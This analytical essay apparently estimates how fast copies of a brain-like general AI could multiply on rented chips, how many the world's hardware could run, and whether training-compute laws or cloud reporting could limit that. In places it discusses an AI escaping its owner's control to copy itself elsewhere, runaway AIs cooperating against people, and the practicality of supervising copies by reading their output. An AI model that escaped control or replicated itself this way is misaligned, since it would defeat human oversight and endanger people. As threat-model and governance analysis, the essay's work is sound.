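- The AI gets out of its owner's control and runs copies of itself elsewhere.
- Other companies or open-source projects build something similar.
- The builder earns so much from its copies that it can outbid everyone else for rented chips.

*Counting AGIs* argued that a company would struggle to get chips it hadn't built, because its rivals would also be bidding for them. Byrnes replied that this affects who owns the copies but not how many there are. If two companies each have a general AI and compete to rent a third company's data centres, those data centres will run a general AI whichever company wins.

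The essay also suggested that a government would keep such an AI on its own secure machines. Byrnes agreed that a government or a cautious company might do that, but he expected it to cause a delay of only a few months.

Another commenter thought Byrnes was overlooking the time it takes to make money. Customers have to decide to buy, and cloud companies have already promised much of their hardware to others. In the first round of chip buying, ordinary customers would still be bidding, so only a small part of the world's computing power would go to the new AI. The commenter added that even this small part could increase the AI population enormously.

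One of the essay's authors also pointed to long contracts and expected few companies to be close behind. If three companies built a general AI instead of one, the number of copies would only triple. A barely general AI would also be less likely to escape than one far more capable than people.

The author thought the number of copies might stay limited for a substantial period because AI progress might stall at about human level, or the next training run might take a long time to prepare. Governments might also impose a pause, developers might hold back voluntarily, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips.

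Byrnes answered that most of these would delay a better AI without limiting how many copies of the existing one could run. A war that stopped chip production would leave the existing chips working, and would give rival governments more reason to steal the AI. He agreed that voluntary restraint might help, though less cautious companies could catch up within a few months. The author replied that a pause might cover every company near the frontier, which would also hold back the less cautious ones.

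Byrnes seems right that a shortage of new chips or a delay to the next model wouldn't stop copies from running on existing hardware. But neither side estimated how quickly a builder could get hold of that hardware.

### A few copies among many chips

In an appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that deliberately running general AI on only a tiny part of the world's hardware, as a precaution, could be less safe than it sounds. He describes the result, in a phrase borrowed from Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent many chips could create many AIs, whose earnings and research would lead to still more. A single AI outside its owner's control could start the same process.

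If companies were already running huge numbers of AIs, a runaway AI would have to compete with them for server space. Karnofsky still considers that situation dangerous, because the AIs might cooperate against people.

Some people think it would be better to invent general AI early, while there are fewer chips for it to spread to. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says this argument is weak if one gaming card can run a copy, because the world already has more than enough chips. The number of chips is still growing, though, and rose 2.6-fold in the latest year according to Epoch AI's figures.

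Most of these chips are used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as smaller companies' language models, image generation, biology, and social media recommendations. A new general AI would have to pay to use those chips, unless somebody gave it access or it took them.

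### How fast could a builder expand?

Here is a simple example of a builder that rents all its extra hardware. It makes these assumptions:

- The builder starts with 100 copies, each on its own H100.
- Renting an H100 costs $3.92 per hour. That is the median on-demand price for November 2026 according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.
- Each copy earns $10 per hour around the clock, or about $88,000 per year.
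- The builder pays rent at the start of each 30-day month, gets paid by customers at the end, and spends everything on more chips.

Renting a chip costs $2,822 a month, and a copy earns $7,200 a month. Each copy therefore earns enough to rent its own chip for another month and about 1.55 additional chips, so the population grows 2.55-fold per month. There would be about 1,700 copies after three months, 28,000 after six and 1.2 million after ten.

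The doubling time is:

Doubling time = 30 days × ln 2 / ln(income ÷ rent)

With these numbers it is 22 days. The result depends a lot on what a copy can earn:

| Income per copy per hour | Growth per month | Doubling time | Doubling time if rents double |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1.3-fold | 85 days | none, since each copy loses money |
| $10 | 2.6-fold | 22 days | 85 days |
| $20 | 5.1-fold | 13 days | 22 days |
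| $50 | 12.8-fold | 8 days | 11 days |

Ten dollars an hour is low pay for skilled work, and a chip might run more than one copy. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, an H100 could run ten. Each chip would then bring in $100 per hour, and the population would double in about six days.

The population would grow more slowly if the builder bought hardware instead of renting it. Epoch AI puts the cost of one large Amazon site built for Anthropic at about $35 billion, for computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100. A copy earning $10 per hour would take seven months to pay that back, even if electricity were free. If new data centres could open instantly, the population would double about every five months. Because they take time to build, doubling would take longer.

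### What would slow it down

Finding customers might be the first problem. They currently pay AI companies roughly $90 billion per year, by the earlier estimate. At $10 per hour, that would pay for only about a million copies, a number the builder in the example would reach in ten months. To keep growing, the builder would have to attract more money than people now spend on AI in total, or charge less, and growth would stop if the price fell to $3.92 per hour.

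AI revenue can rise quickly, however. Anthropic's went from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even with this demand, its spending on computing power reportedly took about three months to double, from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next, compared with 22 days in the example. A general AI could do many more kinds of work than Anthropic's models, so its builder might expand faster.

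Chip rents would also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rental prices in 2026, caused by demand for ordinary LLMs. Sarı found that the median price of the newest chips in his index rose from $2.12 per hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Cloud companies confirmed availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of listings for the newer B200. These are shares of listings, so they don't measure how many chips were free.

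If the rent reached $10 per hour, the builder would make no profit and the chip owners would get all the gains. But that rent would drive away every customer who earned less than $10 from an hour on a chip. Copies could therefore end up on most of the rented hardware even if their builder made little money. This supports Byrnes's point about auctions, but the process would be slower than for a builder with unlimited cash.

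Many chips aren't for rent at any ordinary price. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power. Google says about half of its computing power goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. These companies would have to decide that running the new AI was worth more to them than their current uses of the chips.

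Cloud companies could run copies of the AI on their own hardware and share the revenue with its builder instead of charging rent. Microsoft already does this with OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which may add about 25% to the computing power that OpenAI uses. A similar deal would let the population of copies grow without the builder having to save up for more hardware first.

Competition between AI companies might not be much of an obstacle either. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion per year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. Colossus 1 has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. *Counting AGIs* assumed that rivals would keep such hardware for themselves.

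The supply of chips would eventually limit the builder's growth. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers sold computing power equal to about 13 million H100s in 2025, and sales grow about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, they would sell the equivalent of about 33 million in 2026, or 2.8 million per month. In the example, after ten and a half months the builder would have 1.8 million chips and enough monthly profit to rent 2.8 million more. From then on, it could keep growing at the same pace only by taking over chips that other people were using.

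Epoch AI gives a slower example based on recent trends. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion per year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI thinks it could keep growing as fast as it has only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. A general AI might do that, but new factories and power stations would still take time to build.

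### How many copies could the world run?

Chipmakers had sold AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Chips take a few months to install, so Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million were running. If the total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would be about 50 million by December. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, or half its peak speed, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²² operations per second. Dividing by the running compute gives the maximum number of copies:

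| World's AI chips, in H100s | At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy | At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million (running at the end of 2025) | 160 million | 16 million |
| 50 million (estimate for the end of 2026) | 500 million | 50 million |

Byrnes assumes 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy and expects enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies, which fits the table. He would also count home computers. About 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards had been sold when he wrote in early 2023, and each could run roughly one copy, so those cards alone would have added little.

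The maximum could be far lower. The commenter who thought a brain-like algorithm would suit these chips badly proposed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per copy, which would allow only 500,000 copies worldwide. Limited memory could also reduce all these numbers.

Better software would raise the maximum number of copies without any new chips. One commenter on *Counting AGIs* expected the first general AI to waste a lot of computation, and to find ways to use much less within hours or days. Another asked why it would be so quick, given that brilliant human researchers already look for such improvements and don't find them every few days. That objection makes sense for one AI working at human speed, but a million copies could try many more ideas.

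The maximum also affects whether AIs could survive without people. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers the argument that an AI wouldn't want to get rid of humans because nobody would be left to run the power grid and the chip factories. He finds this argument much less reassuring if existing chips can run hundreds of millions of AIs to do that work.

Making training cheaper does nothing to lower the maximum. If an AI needs only ten chips for training, the rest of the world's chips are still there, and they can run just as many copies as they could after an expensive run. The possible growth from the first count is:

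Maximum ÷ first count = speed of the world's AI chips ÷ speed of the training cluster

The compute needed to run each copy cancels out. The next table is based on a world total of 50 million H100s, with one copy per chip. The last column shows how long the population would take to reach the maximum if it kept growing 2.55-fold per month, ignoring all the obstacles above.

| H100s used for training | First count | Maximum | Possible growth | Time to reach it |
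|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 50 million | 50-fold | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50 million | 500-fold | 7 months |
| 10 | 10 | 50 million | 5 million-fold | 16 months |

Starting with ten copies instead of a million delays the maximum by about a year in this example. A year is a long time in AI development, but the initial number of copies still could not be used to predict how many there would be two or three years later.

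### Laws based on training compute

Several laws require extra oversight of AI models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the weights. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

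Estimates for brain-efficient training range from about 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, far below these thresholds. The costs in the table assume an H100 that rents for $3.92 per hour and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Training run | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with California and New York | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1,000 times smaller | 10,000 times smaller | $11,000 |
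| 6.3 × 10²² FLOP (20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) | 160 times smaller | 1,600 times smaller | $69,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Cotra's lifetime anchor) | 10 times smaller | 100 times smaller | $1.1 million |

By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to pass all three thresholds.

The European Commission also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which it generally treats a model that can produce text or images as general-purpose. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed this threshold, so a company offering such a model in Europe would have some duties, mainly documentation. The Commission can also decide that a model below the higher threshold poses a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

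Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much. Ten H100s can perform 10²² operations in less than 12 days, and OpenAI used about 30 times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. A law strict enough to cover the least compute-intensive brain-like AGI would also cover a great many ordinary university projects.

### Could governments limit running instead?

Running a large population takes far more hardware than training the AI if training is brain-efficient. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. For a million copies, that gives:

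| Running compute per copy | H100s | Power | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | $3.4 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 million | 1.4 gigawatts | $34 billion |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 million | 140 gigawatts | $3.4 trillion |

Running even the number of copies in the first row would take as much electricity as about 110,000 American homes use, based on Epoch AI's comparison for OpenAI's data centres. Running the number in the last row would take about twice as many chips as the world has. A data centre of this size would be hard for a government to miss, even if it couldn't detect a training run on ten chips.

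Ownership is also concentrated: Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Rules for these five companies, which operate mostly under one government, would therefore cover most of the hardware. But the other 29% was equivalent to 5.8 million H100s, enough to run 58 million copies if each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

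The revoked US executive order set a threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second, which would suit this purpose better than the thresholds for training compute. At half its theoretical speed, a cluster of that size could run 500,000 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, or 50,000 at 10¹⁵, no matter how little compute their training took.

Few rules on cloud customers have dealt with running copies of an AI. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model with potential for malicious use. The provider would not have to report a customer who only ran copies of a finished AI, but it would know who the customer was.

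A newer US rule covers running AI as well as training it. Since November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Before that, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. A government can therefore regulate access to chips as well as shipments. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, so a general AI run by an American company could spread through American data centres without breaking it.

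A limit on running copies would need something different, such as requiring cloud companies to report any customer using more than a certain number of chips. These companies already measure chip use for billing. A customer could divide its copies among many providers, so the regulator would have to add up the reports.

The regulator would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. A hundred thousand chips serving an ordinary chatbot might look much like the same number running a million general AIs. The regulator could ask every large user what its chips are being used for, which seems manageable while there are few such users. All five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks would have been well above 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

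None of this would catch small groups, even if together they ran as many copies as a large company. Ten H100s would draw only about 14 kilowatts. Byrnes thinks one or a few AIs with the scientific ability of John von Neumann could cause a catastrophe. Limits on running AIs at large scale wouldn't prevent that. They would help more with Karnofsky's worry that AIs could outnumber people.

### Would a small start make AI easier to govern?

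Byrnes pointed out that the brain's training-to-running ratio differs hugely from Karnofsky's, then suggested that the difference might not matter much for governance. Even if the brain's ratio doesn't carry over to AI and only a few closely watched companies can train a general AI, he expects the weights to get out sooner or later. Other people could then adapt the AI to their own purposes, which he thinks is about as risky as training a new one and takes far less computing power. Many groups would end up with a general AI, however much computing power it took to train.

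We can infer little about timing from this argument. If only five companies can train the AI, good security might keep it among them for years. But their security makes no difference once the method is public if anyone with $69,000 can train the AI.

Byrnes doubts the more hopeful view that large, responsible developers, with many more copies than careless small ones, would use them to protect everyone else. He compares the situation to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which powerful governments full of intelligent people have failed to ban. In the discussion of *Counting AGIs*, he added that even millions of obedient AIs would find it extremely hard to protect the world from AIs that nobody controlled.

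But a period with few copies could be useful because it would give people time to test the AI, improve security around the weights, and negotiate with other developers before the AI had spread through the economy. Supervision would also be more practical. An AI that processes ten tokens per second gets through about 650,000 words per day, and a person reading for eight hours gets through about 114,000. Reading everything would take about 5.7 people per copy, or 570 people for a hundred copies, which a large company could afford, and 5.7 million for a million copies. Supervising the AI this way works only if it thinks in readable text, as many LLMs partly do and a brain-like AGI might not.

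In the growth example, going from a hundred copies to a million took about ten months at $10 per hour and would take less than four at $50. A builder could lengthen this period by choosing not to expand. Laws usually take longer than that to write, so a government that wanted to use the period would need rules ready beforehand.

Byrnes expects the important discoveries to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. He thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate that work. Campaigns against LLMs might help these researchers, who can present their methods as the safer alternative. If the method were public when the first AI worked, other groups could train their own within weeks, and the first builder's decision to stay small would have little effect on the total number of copies.
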